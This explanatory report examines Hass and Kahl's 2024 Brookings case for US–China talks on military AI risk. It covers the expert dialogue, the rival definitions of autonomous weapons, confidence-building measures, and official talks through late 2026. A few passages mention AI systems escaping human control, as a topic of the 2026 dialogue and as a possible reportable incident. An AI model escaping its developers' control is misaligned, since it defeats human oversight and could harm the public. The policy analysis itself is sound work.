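# Hass and Kahl's case for a US–China dialogue on military AI risk

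## What did Hass and Kahl argue, and on what evidence?

*Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* is a commentary of about 1,100 words by Ryan Hass and Colin Kahl, published on 5 April 2024 by the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. Hass and Kahl argued that the American and Chinese governments should talk directly about the risks of military AI despite their rivalry. They based much of their case on what a group of American and Chinese experts had achieved in private meetings, held since 2019, about those risks. The two countries lead the world in building AI into their armed forces, including sensors, software that sorts intelligence, command systems and weapons, and no treaty deals specifically with how either may use it. Their governments held their first official talks on AI in May 2024, shortly after the commentary appeared, and then went more than two years without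 another round.

### The authors and the occasion

Hass and Kahl had both held relevant government posts. Hass worked in the political section of the US embassy in Beijing from 2009 to 2012. According to his Brookings CV (2025), he was director for China, Taiwan and Mongolia from 2013 to 2017 on the staff of the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign policy for the president. Kahl was national security adviser to Joe Biden during the last years of Biden's vice presidency, according to his Center for a New American Security biography. He was then under secretary of defense for policy from April 2021 to July 2023, according to Stanford's CISAC. Neither held office when they wrote, but both took part in the private meetings, where Kahl headed the American team.

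Diplomats call official talks between governments Track I dialogue. Track II dialogue means unofficial talks between experts and former officials, who cannot bind their governments. According to the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), these meetings allow conversations that officials "sometimes cannot or will not" have. R. David Edelman, another member of the American team, said in Brookings' podcast *From Geneva* (2026) that governments keep "total deniability", so they can take up an idea from the talks or walk away from it. The United States and China had some experience with informal channels. A dialogue on nuclear strategy ran from 2004 until 2019 with serving officials alongside the experts, a hybrid that the Nuclear Threat Initiative classes as Track 1.5 in *Risky Business*.

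Hass and Kahl were responding to a summit in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023, at which Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed government talks on AI. In its summary of the meeting, the White House (2023) wrote that the leaders "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" through such talks. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2023) listed the talks among several areas in which the presidents had agreed to promote dialogue and cooperation. Neither government mentioned military AI in connection with the talks, so Hass and Kahl's emphasis on it was their own proposal and went beyond what the presidents had announced. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2023) called the agreement a "modest deliverable" and noted that its form and substance remained unclear. The agenda was therefore still open when Hass and Kahl published, less than six weeks before officials first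 met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 (Associated Press, 2024).

### Five years of private meetings

The dialogue grew out of a July 2019 conference at Tsinghua University in Beijing, which included a session on AI. Brookings then approached the Chinese side about regular talks, according to Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), a public discussion among members of both teams. The first round was held that October. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue from the Brookings side, said that AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human Go players, had shown how fast AI was improving. He said people in both capitals were talking about an arms race, but the two sides communicated very little on the subject. Meserole and his colleagues also thought that rules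 for military AI might spread the way norms against the spread of nuclear weapons had, starting between two superpowers and then reaching other countries.

The Berggruen Institute, a Los Angeles think tank, and the Minderoo Foundation, the philanthropy of the Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest, paid for the work. The teams met in what Hass and Kahl call neutral countries, and by video during the pandemic. "Neutral" seems to mean little more than "neither American nor Chinese", since the ninth meeting, on 18 February 2024, was in Munich, and Germany is a US ally.

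Hass and Kahl write that the teams kept the dialogue private partly to help the two governments gain the confidence to deal with each other officially. Meserole said the teams published nothing about it for the first few years, and he credited the privacy, along with dinners and side conversations, with much of the trust between participants. Each side circulated memos before the early rounds, and he found the most useful were those explaining how each team understood the ways AI systems fail. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, a research center at Stanford, wrote scenarios about accidents with AI-enabled weapons and took care that nobody could tell which country was at fault. The Chinese team wrote some scenarios too, and Schneider found it informative that the two sides worried about different ones. When the teams met in person, Americans and Chinese could play on the same side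 in the scenarios.

Hass and Kahl report four points of agreement from all this:

- The use of AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law, in particular with the principles of distinction and proportionality. Distinction obliges an attacker to tell combatants and military targets from civilians and civilian property, and to aim only at the former. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm that the attacker expects would be excessive next to the concrete military advantage.
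- Such weapons should operate under appropriate human oversight or control.
- Humans must keep control of the final decision to use nuclear weapons, and must bear responsibility for it.
- The teams needed a glossary, because they could not be sure that they meant the same things by the same words.

### The glossary

Xiao said that the teams were encouraged by the five recognized nuclear powers, which published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022 after ten years of difficult discussion. The AI teams chose a less demanding method, comparing definitions that each government's agencies had already published rather than negotiating shared wording. The Chinese experts proposed 64 terms and the Americans 42, and they reached a "joint interpretation" of 25, according to Tsinghua CISS's interim report on the dialogue (2024). In Munich they discussed the first six: lethality, human-machine interaction,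 weapons systems, autonomous weapons systems, unmanned systems, and the pair "autonomy and automation". That same month, CISS researchers Sun Chenghao and Liu Yuan suggested in *Getting Along in the Complex World of AI* (2024) that the official talks might also start with terminology.

The teams began publishing the results in August 2024 as parallel glossaries, one by each side. The entries on autonomous weapons show why comparing definitions is useful. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) uses the Pentagon's definition: a weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets" without further input from its operator. This explicitly includes systems that a human supervisor can override. Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) follows a 2022 Chinese government working paper and divides autonomous weapons into "unacceptable"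 and "acceptable" ones. An unacceptable weapon has at least five features: it is lethal, no human intervenes at any point in its mission, nobody can stop it once it starts, it kills indiscriminately, and it learns in ways that humans cannot predict. An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous, provided that humans keep control and can step in at any time.

A drone that picks its own targets but has an abort switch is an autonomous weapon under the American definition, but it cannot be an unacceptable one under the Chinese wording, because someone can stop it. If the two governments agreed only to prohibit "autonomous weapons", an American official would take the ban to cover the drone. The Chinese government wants to prohibit the unacceptable kind and merely regulate the rest. A Chinese official could therefore take the ban to cover only machines with all five features, which it is hard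 to imagine an army wanting.

Human control raises the same difficulty. For the American experts, "meaningful human control" requires that operators make informed decisions, that they know enough about the target and the weapon to judge whether an attack is lawful, and that designers test the weapon and operators train on it properly. The Chinese experts say this is not an official military term and understand it as human confirmation at critical moments, such as verifying the target and launching the strike. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a joint piece by the Brookings scholar Melanie Sisson and members of both delegations, Sun later warned that in many systems nominally under human control, the person has little real opportunity to intervene. The experts agree on "appropriate" oversight, but how much control is enough remains largely unsettled.

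The method also depends on governments having published something to compare. The Chinese entries draw on military encyclopedias, national standards and the work of scholars as well as on official papers, so some comparisons are between Pentagon policy and Chinese reference works. Brookings also warns that none of the American definitions is authoritative. Schneider said in 2025 that the United States had published policies on military AI, while the participants were still waiting for similar public statements from the Chinese side.

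### The argument in steps

Hass and Kahl wrote a commentary and not a proof, but the steps of their argument are easy enough to separate:

1. The United States and China lead the world in AI for national security, with the United States notably ahead.
2. The technology is moving faster than the two governments' understanding of each other.
3. Misunderstanding between nuclear-armed powers is dangerous.
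4. American and Chinese experts have shown, through years of rivalry and a pandemic, that the two sides can narrow their differences on military AI.
5. Therefore the governments should talk to each other now, while Washington also works with allies and partners on shared principles for managing the risks.

Few people would dispute that the two countries lead, and the argument would hold even if the American advantage were much smaller. The claim about poor understanding is closer to an assertion, since Hass and Kahl give no example of one government misreading the other's military AI. It is still plausible, because Schneider reported that the war games exposed points on which even these two teams, who had known each other for years, misperceived each other. Nothing in the earlier steps supports the part about allies. Hass and Kahl simply state that Washington will need to broaden support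 for its own vision.

### From experts to governments

The weakest step in the argument is the one from agreement among unofficial experts to agreement between governments. Experts in a Track II meeting can agree partly because none of them has to change a weapons program afterwards or defend the result to a legislature or a general staff. When a journalist asked in 2025 how the two countries' military uses of AI compared, Schneider began by saying that nobody in the dialogue could speak for either side's military.

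Some of the experts' points of agreement largely repeated what their governments had each said separately. China's 2022 working paper required acceptable autonomous weapons to respect distinction and proportionality and to stay under human control. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". This overlap makes it easier to believe that the governments could sign the same text, but it also makes the experts' agreement weaker evidence of narrowed differences than Hass and Kahl suggest. The experts went further on nuclear weapons, where the two governments had made no joint statement. Biden and Xi endorsed the experts' nuclear principle in Lima in November 2024, so Kahl could fairly say that the experts had agreed on it first. The public record does not establish whether they helped to bring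 about that endorsement.

The teams were also closer to power than the word "unofficial" suggests, which strengthens the argument. The Pentagon's former policy chief led one team. The other included two retired senior colonels, and the Chinese glossary group had two members from the National University of Defense Technology, a military institution. People like these can take ideas back to their governments but cannot make commitments on their behalf. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao described an "expertise-authority gap": much of the knowledge about the most advanced AI is in companies and universities, while governments have the authority to make policy and manage crises. She was discussing AI safety more broadly and thought the main obstacles there were "less technical than political"; if that is also true of military AI, the experts have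 been working on the smaller obstacle.

The evidence is Hass and Kahl's own account of closed meetings in which they took part. They quote no minutes and do not describe how any particular disagreement changed over the talks. An outsider can check little besides the glossary. Tsinghua CISS dated its own account of the same nine rounds 6 April 2024, one day after the commentary. It claimed "significant consensus" but mentioned only one of the four points that Hass and Kahl list, the glossary, so at that time the other three rested on the American account alone. On weapons, it reported a plan for a working group that would simulate military uses of AI and develop rules from them. The two accounts do not contradict each other, and Chinese participants later supported part of the American one. Lu Chuanying, a cybersecurity scholar on the Chinese team, said in 2025 that almost everyone in the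 war games had stressed keeping a human in the loop.

Hass and Kahl do not weigh the benefits of a dialogue against its drawbacks. For instance, they do not consider what Washington might reveal in the talks or concede to keep them going. Nor do they reply to skeptics, such as those who doubt Beijing's good faith. These omissions are understandable in so short a piece, but they mean the case will mostly persuade people who already think talks have few drawbacks.

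*CISS Hosts the XIV Round* (2026), published by Tsinghua CISS, reports that more than 40 people attended the dialogue's 14th round, in Munich in February 2026. By then the discussion had moved toward AI systems escaping human control and misuse of AI by non-state groups. In *From Geneva*, recorded that summer, Hass looked back on seven years of the dialogue and described less steady progress than the "sustained productive engagements" of the 2024 text. He called progress "very jagged", with some meetings that seemed to achieve nothing before the talks suddenly became more productive. He expected official talks to go the same way, and he called the Biden administration's single attempt "shambolic" because the two sides had arrived with different ideas of the agenda. Edelman said the dialogue took place in a context of mutual interest, not mutual trust. Xiao, by contrast, had said in 2025 that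 the experts had come to trust one another, though new sanctions sometimes made it harder for them to meet.

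## What did they want the governments to discuss, and how would talking lower the risk?

In their Brookings commentary, Hass and Kahl propose that the official talks cover military AI, threats to infrastructure and public safety, and AI-made disinformation. Only the first is plainly a military subject, although nearly all of their evidence comes from a dialogue about national security.

### The three agenda items

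On military AI, Hass and Kahl wanted officials to discuss how to avoid "unintended military escalation". They suggested doing this by keeping AI-enabled systems under appropriate human oversight and within international law. The danger is usually called inadvertent escalation, meaning that a conflict grows more serious although neither side intended it. It can result from an accident or from a deliberate act whose effect one side misjudges. As an example of misjudgment, Thomas Shugart, a retired US Navy captain at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), cites Germany's march through Belgium in 1914, which Germany did not expect to make Britain declare war (CNAS, *Autonomy and International Stability*, 2024).

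Human oversight helps mainly with accidents, because a person may notice that a machine is about to make an error. It does much less to prevent misjudgment, which is a human failing. The law of war is a less obvious remedy because it mostly protects civilians. A weapon could fully comply with the rules of distinction and proportionality and still start a war by firing on a warship that nobody had ordered it to attack.

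Hass and Kahl's "mutual vulnerability" category includes AI systems that help someone attack hospitals, dams, water treatment plants, power grids or air traffic control, or develop and release a dangerous pathogen. They do not say who the attacker would be. Neither government wants criminals to shut down its hospitals or terrorists to spread a virus, so their interests largely coincide against such groups. An article from Tsinghua CISS calls AI-enabled cyber and biological misuse by non-state groups "logical starting points" for renewed talks. If the attacker is the other government, the subject becomes a military one and is much harder to discuss.

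On disinformation, they urge both governments to learn from cybersecurity and set clear guidelines early for AI-generated media in politics. They do not say what the guidelines should contain, but they ask four questions:

- How can the governments establish where a deepfake came from, and what its makers intended, when it interferes in an election or undermines confidence in leaders?
- How should they require watermarks or other labels on AI-generated media?
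- Where do the limits of acceptable state behavior in AI-enabled information operations lie?
- Which channels should they use to clarify their intentions when synthetic media from one country start to circulate in the other?

Labelling is largely a technical matter, but limits on state behavior would require each government to restrain its own operations. The two governments might not even agree on what counts as an attack. The political scientist Erica Lonergan notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) that China sees AI's security risks partly as risks to the regime and the Communist Party. A Chinese official might therefore object to a satirical video of Xi that an American official would regard as free speech.

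Hass had already drawn up an agenda with Graham Webster, a China scholar at Stanford, in Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue*. It is more concrete about weapons than Hass and Kahl's. Webster and Hass wanted the two countries to develop common expectations about how rigorously armies test AI-enabled systems before fielding them. They also suggested, as an early win, a shared understanding that only humans can make nuclear launch decisions. Biden and Xi later endorsed that principle, which Hass and Kahl mention among the experts' points of agreement but leave off their agenda.

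Both agendas include labels for AI-generated media. Hass and Kahl drop the roadmap's standards for sharing data on subjects such as climate and disease, and add infrastructure, pathogens and state-run information operations. Webster and Hass also said what to keep off the table. They excluded export controls, the US rules that restrict the sale of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China, because the Biden administration would not bargain over them, and China's domestic surveillance, because condemning it would lead the talks nowhere. Hass and Kahl list no exclusions. This looks like a step backward, because Webster and Hass warned that a badly scoped channel could become a forum for the "ritual airing of grievances", and deepfakes of each other's leaders could easily prompt such grievances.

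### From conversation to lower risk

Hass and Kahl give only one sentence to how the dialogue would lower the risk. They write that exploring the agenda would improve the chances of finding "new confidence-building measures" for military AI, along with safety measures for other shared risks. They do not define confidence-building measures, which are voluntary, non-binding steps, such as notifications or hotlines, that make rivals less likely to misread each other. Arms control agreements, by contrast, limit the weapons or capabilities states may have or use, and usually include some means of checking compliance.

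Lonergan applies this distinction to the dialogue and incident channel that the two governments agreed to set up in September 2026. Neither measure would slow AI development or change the balance of power, and neither includes verification or enforcement. She concludes that they are not arms control and that it makes more sense to judge them by whether they reduce secrecy and help rivals communicate.

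The modest option is more practical for military AI because each side could verify a rule about lights or safe distances, but not a treaty limiting autonomy. According to Shugart's report for CNAS, an outsider can see the position, lights and markings of an uncrewed ship or aircraft, and sometimes its weapons. The outsider cannot tell whether a distant operator or the craft's own software is steering it, or what rules it follows when attacked.

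Lonergan had examined the Cold War record earlier in *Confidence Building Measures for the Cyber Domain* (Strategic Studies Quarterly, 2018), which she wrote with Shawn Lonergan under the name Erica Borghard. They describe four ways confidence-building measures reassure a rival. A government can open its military activities to view, for example by inviting observers to an exercise. It can limit activities that would alarm the other side. It can keep a line of communication open to explain itself in a crisis. And it can behave predictably, so that a rival notices any departure from routine and has time to prepare.

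Their main example is the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, which 35 states initially signed. It called for at least 21 days' voluntary notice of maneuvers by more than 25,000 troops within 250 kilometers of a border. An officer who saw a large force gathering could then check whether anyone had announced it, and had more reason to worry if no one had. Some people worried that a government could use an announced exercise to hide preparations for an attack. According to Lonergan and her co-author, governments dealt with this by becoming more open. By 2011 the rules required 42 days' notice and applied to exercises of 9,000 troops or 250 tanks.

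Washington and Moscow began with small steps. Ashford (2021), in *Build cooperation cycles, not security spirals*, traces confidence-building measures to the 1960s, when the Berlin and Cuba crises led the superpowers to set up a hotline. In 1988 they agreed to notify each other before launching ballistic missiles, and Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026) reports that the United States and Russia still do so. China has a similar agreement with Russia, so Beijing is already familiar with the idea.

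The results were good but limited. The US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 made collisions and near-collisions between the two navies fewer and less severe, according to Shugart, but Soviet warships were still shouldering American ones in the 1980s. Lonergan and her co-author do not consider confidence-building measures the most effective source of Cold War stability, and they think arms control played an important role. It is also hard to know how much any of these agreements helped, because fear of nuclear war restrained both governments throughout.

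The Cold War model suits some uses of AI better than others. Governments can announce movements of troops and missiles, and satellites can see them. Lonergan and her co-author quote the cybersecurity scholar Herbert Lin, who saw no cyber equivalent of large troop movements, because a state can deploy cyber forces "with few visible indicators". Software that writes malicious code or produces deepfakes is similarly hard to observe. Advance notice would do little for those parts of the agenda, so the governments would have to rely mostly on agreed limits and on explaining their actions afterwards. A precedent from the 2016 US election campaign is not very encouraging. President Obama used a link between the American and Russian nuclear risk centers to warn President Putin that the laws of armed conflict applied in cyberspace, but Lonergan and her co-author say it is uncertain whether the message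 had any effect.

Speed makes misreading more dangerous. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (Global Challenges Foundation, 2025) warns that AI helps armed forces react faster, which leaves less time for human judgment, and that commanders may follow an AI system's recommendation instead of waiting for a detailed analysis. In AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), American and Chinese security experts warn that if an AI system disrupted the networks that control nuclear weapons or mounted a military cyberattack, a government might have only minutes to decide whether the other country had attacked it. People misread signals even without that pressure. Swaine (2026), in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, describes a closed-door crisis simulation in which the American team thought it was signaling restraint and the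 Chinese team saw preparations for combat.

### An illustration: a collision at sea

Suppose an uncrewed American patrol vessel is steering itself across the South China Sea at night. It turns sharply and hits a Chinese destroyer, injuring several sailors. This case is invented, but *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (CNAS, 2026), by Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler, raises a similar one, in which two countries' drone ships collide.

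1. The Chinese captain has seen an uncrewed vessel turn toward the destroyer and ram it. The captain cannot tell whether an American operator ordered the turn or the software made a mistake.
2. The American control room has a lost signal, or a track that ends in a sudden turn. A broken sensor, a software fault and Chinese jamming could all look much the same for the first few hours.
3. Each side fills the gap with a suspicion. Beijing may suspect a deliberate attack, in waters it considers its own. Washington may suspect that the destroyer provoked the vessel to see how its software would respond, a kind of spying that Shugart calls "stimulative intelligence". If Chinese sailors then haul the damaged vessel aboard, Washington may see a theft.
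4. Both sides have reasons to hurry. Shugart argues that in missile warfare at sea, victory is likely to go to the navy that attacks effectively first, so a commander who expects an attack has a strong incentive not to wait for it.

Existing rules would not help much. Shugart (2024) points out in *Uncrewed but Confident* that a 2014 US–China memorandum on encounters at sea and in the air appears to exclude uncrewed warships. Under it, commanders should not shine lasers at people, but it has no rule about blinding a drone's sensors or jamming its controls. A similar gap has already mattered between the US and Russia. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American drone over the Black Sea, flew in front of it and eventually struck it. Shugart writes that this would have violated the US–Russian agreement on incidents at sea if the aircraft had been crewed.

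Without a shared vocabulary, the Chinese side could misread the first American message. If Washington reported that the vessel had been "autonomous, under human control", a Chinese officer might conclude that a person had confirmed the turn, and so that the collision was deliberate. The American sender might have meant only that a supervisor could have intervened. Comparing definitions beforehand, as the Brookings and Tsinghua teams did, prevents that misreading, but it cannot show that the message is true.

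The US Navy could also have announced in advance that uncrewed vessels would be in the area that week, described their lights and markings, and given a radio frequency for contacting their operators. The Chinese captain would then have known what the vessel was and could have kept further away. Shugart also suggests a procedure for announcing that a drone has "gone rogue". If the control room lost contact half an hour before the collision, such a warning might have prevented it. However, a navy that announces its patrols gives away where they are, and China might refuse to acknowledge the notices if it thought that doing so conceded the Americans' right to be there.

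A hotline would be most useful after the impact. An American commander could say that nobody had ordered the turn, that no other forces were moving, and that the Navy wanted to recover the vessel. The Chinese side could ask for other drones to withdraw and watch whether they did, which would be better evidence than an apology. The two countries already have suitable lines. According to an article in War on the Rocks, they announced a presidential link in April 1998 and agreed on a defense telephone link in February 2008. An article in Lawfare suggests that they could agree to discuss AI incidents on existing hotlines. These lines would help only if somebody answered, which skeptics doubt.

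Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance* distinguishes governance, which makes AI-related military crises less likely, from preparedness, which limits the harm if one happens. Notification mostly belongs to governance and the hotline to preparedness. Notification probably helps most, because it works before anyone is hurt or angry, but it also requires the most from the two navies. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes a broader Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the 1972 naval agreement, as a forum for sharing information about the deployment of military systems that use machine learning.

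None of these measures would help if Washington had ordered the ramming. Shugart also expects that governments may set such rules aside in a full-blown crisis. But he thinks a government may find it easier to back down after losing an uncrewed system than after losing a crew. In this example, that would apply to Washington but not to Beijing, because Chinese sailors were injured.

### What counts as human oversight?

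The vocabulary problem extends beyond messages between navies. During the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026, an American strike hit a school in the town of Minab and killed about 120 children. Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, helped hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the campaign, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Press reports citing US officials blame the school strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

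Maven reportedly ran Claude, a model made by Anthropic. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in Minab.

Suppose an officer did approve the strike, but relied on outdated intelligence. That would arguably count as human control for the Chinese experts in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, who ask for human confirmation at critical moments, but not for the American experts, who also require an informed decision.

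A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds on average. Many officers can work at once, so we can't tell from this figure how long anyone spent on a given target. Still, the pace shows why a promise of "appropriate" oversight means little until governments say what the person reviewing a target must know, how much time they must have, and whether they can realistically say no.

### A standing dialogue

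Hass and Kahl left the form of the talks open. Godek and Elmgren propose a much more specific design in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). They want a permanent body through which the two governments would develop shared definitions of AI risks and incidents, exchange information routinely, set procedures for notifying each other of incidents, and review incidents afterwards. Appointed representatives would lead a coordinating group, and subgroups under it would include technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists from both the military and civilian sides. The governments would build this structure in phases.

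The review function adds to what Hass and Kahl proposed. After a collision like the one above, investigators might need weeks to find the cause, long after the hotline call had ended. Godek and Elmgren would handle such a case through both the new body and existing defense channels, including the telephone link, which they want to adapt for military AI in the physical world. Their four functions cover notice of incidents but do not mention advance notice of deployments, which might have prevented the collision.

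Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of January 1998, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea and in the air. They argue that Washington and Beijing can keep such a dialogue going if meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit. The two militaries were still holding maritime safety talks in Hawaii in November 2025 and planned to meet again in 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chinese Navy*. But Doshi (2020) judged the agreement less binding, detailed, operational and effective than the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. A similar agreement for AI could easily have the same weaknesses unless the two governments also agree on which incidents they must report, how quickly, and to whom.

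## What have the official talks produced since 2024?

American and Chinese officials have agreed on one principle about nuclear weapons. They have also agreed to a regular AI dialogue, a channel for warning each other of AI incidents, and a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary announced a wider agreement on human involvement in military decisions, but so far the American account is the only source for it. Most of the evidence comes from readouts, which are governments' published summaries of their own diplomatic meetings. Each government chooses what to include, so a commitment that both have published deserves more trust than one that only one side reports.

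### Geneva, May 2024

Tarun Chhabra, senior director for technology and national security at the White House, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American delegation to Geneva on 14 May 2024. They brought colleagues from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. On the Chinese side, the White House listed the foreign ministry, the science ministry, the industry ministry, the economic planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's central foreign affairs office. The list includes no defense ministry or military body from either country. Hass and Kahl had put military AI first on their agenda, and the Geneva meeting was not the military dialogue they wanted.

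The governments issued no joint statement and described the meeting separately the next day, according to Keaten and Chan's *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* (2024). Both called the discussion constructive and acknowledged that AI brings risks as well as benefits. Otherwise, each side mainly published its own complaint. The Americans had raised concerns over "the misuse of AI, including by the PRC", but their spokesperson did not say what the misuse was. The Chinese foreign ministry had taken a "stern stance" on American "restrictions and pressure" in AI, which almost certainly meant export controls.

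*Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary from the Singapore international studies school RSIS, describes a meeting of mid-level officials for which both countries had "set the bar low". Its author, Manoj Harjani, thought the meeting was valuable mainly as a precedent.

American writers later blamed a mismatch between the delegations. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that Washington sent technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while Beijing sent foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. That fits Hass's recollection that the two sides arrived with different ideas of the agenda. But Singer slightly oversimplifies the contrast, because four of the six Chinese bodies on the White House's list deal with technology or the economy.

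Geopolitechs' newsletter analysis, *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, describes those four as supporting agencies. It suggests that Beijing saw the talks much as it had seen earlier climate talks, partly as a technical discussion and partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, while Washington wanted a specialized channel for managing risk. If so, sending diplomats suited Beijing's purpose, and the Americans may have mistaken a different purpose for a lack of seriousness. This is an analyst's interpretation, not an official Chinese account, but it fits the delegation list better than Singer's does.

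### Lima and the long gap

Six months later, on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is still the two governments' clearest agreement on military AI. Chinese experts treat it as a real commitment. Sun Chenghao, the Tsinghua researcher, calls it an existing consensus that the two countries can build on.

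The United States had made the same commitment on its own in 2022, and RSIS notes that in early May 2024, days before the Geneva talks, a State Department official publicly urged China to match it. The main change at Lima was therefore that China accepted a pledge Washington had already made. A newsletter on Chinese AI safety policy, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, credits the Geneva dialogue with producing the agreement. That is possible, but the White House summary of Geneva did not mention nuclear weapons, and the order of events alone does not show that one meeting led to the other.

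The Lima principle covers only the decision to launch, not the software that might detect a missile, estimate where it is going or recommend a response. If an AI system wrongly reported an incoming attack and a president with ten minutes to decide believed it and ordered a launch, the principle would still have been respected, because a human made the decision. Sun thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command and communications is unrealistic. He wants the two governments to agree on red lines within those systems and on more detailed ways of assessing the risks, and then to bring in other nuclear powers. The principle also came without any means of checking compliance, although it is hard to see how an outsider could check whether a human or a machine makes a launch decision.

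Official talks on AI risk then stopped. Harjani had warned that a second Trump administration might suspend them, but Biden's officials did not hold another round in their remaining eight months after Geneva either. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a 2025 paper from Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, called the talks' outcomes modest.

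### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Afterwards, China's foreign ministry said the two presidents had held a "constructive exchange" on AI and agreed to establish a dialogue between their governments. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ranked the planned talks on "AI protocols" among the three most important achievements of the visit.

The two governments described the dialogue differently. Bessent said it aimed to stop powerful AI models from spreading to non-state actors. The Chinese announcement gave no details of scope, and before the summit Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, had spoken more broadly of a "race to the top" on safety. As with the Geneva talks two years earlier, the governments had agreed to meet without first settling the agenda.

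Some commentators connect the revival with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic restricted access to the model in April 2026, citing a leap in its hacking ability, as Epoch AI recounts in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). The model did become part of the argument for talking. On the eve of the summit, Singer pointed out that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and that Chinese models could probably soon do the same. Bessent had warned that criminals or others could use AI to attack American banks on a large scale. In Beijing, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an old and well-regarded think tank, also cited Mythos as an example of how fast AI was advancing.

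Before Mythos was released, some Chinese figures already wanted talks. In January Zhao Hai, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, called at Davos for a revival of the official dialogue, and in February Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks. The evidence is thin and does not establish that Mythos led the governments to resume talks. At most, the model gave both sides a new, concrete reason to do something that people in Beijing were already proposing.

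According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted AI on the September summit's agenda because it feared losing ground, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a Shanghai conference on 17 July. The partnerships might explain some of the American interest in the summit, but not the decision to talk, which Trump and Xi had made two months before the conference.

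The Chinese scholar Xiao Qian called a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and proposed narrower steps, including exchanges on how to evaluate AI safety, joint or parallel scenario exercises and a way to communicate about AI incidents. Cai Cuihong, of Fudan University, also supported incident reporting and exchanges on testing methods, but said China would not let itself be "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States had defined alone. These were personal views, though they help to shape the debate in Beijing.

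### Washington, September 2026

Bessent had suggested that talks could start within four to eight weeks of the Beijing summit, but they started after about eighteen. On 20 September, 28 months after Geneva, officials discussed AI during the eighth round of the two countries' trade consultations, held in the United States. China's commerce ministry confirmed the discussion and called it the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the consultations as "candid, in-depth and constructive", which, like the adjectives used after Geneva, reveals little.

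White House and State Department officials led the American side in 2024, while the Treasury secretary took a leading part in 2026. Trade officials were already meeting often, so they could add AI to an existing schedule. But a tariff dispute could now interrupt the AI talks, and a trade delegation is poorly suited to discussing military systems such as autonomous warships.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, quotes him as wanting the two countries to work together to prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI and keep it under human control. The US had complained in Geneva about China's misuse of AI. Xi also said the two sides should not "guard against each other", which sounds like a milder version of the old protest about export controls.

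Both governments published the main results:

- **The dialogue.** Officials will exchange views on the "risks and benefits" of the technology. The White House calls this the US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue, using the Trump administration's term for advanced AI.
- **The incident channel.** The governments will set up a direct line through which either can warn the other of a serious AI incident.

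The two texts are close, but they use different names for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports a White House announcement that both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence". The Chinese ministry's list, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), uses "AI" throughout. The difference is small, but it is a reason for caution about accepting one government's description of what both have agreed.

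The incident channel is the most concrete result for AI, but it still lacks the details it needs to work. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that before the summit the Americans had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. The White House did not define an incident when it announced the agreement. The term might cover a model that escapes its developer's control, a cyberattack by criminals and a collision between drones, or only one of these. Berkowitz adds that it was unclear what the governments would have to tell each other. On 10 November Bessent was still describing the channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish.

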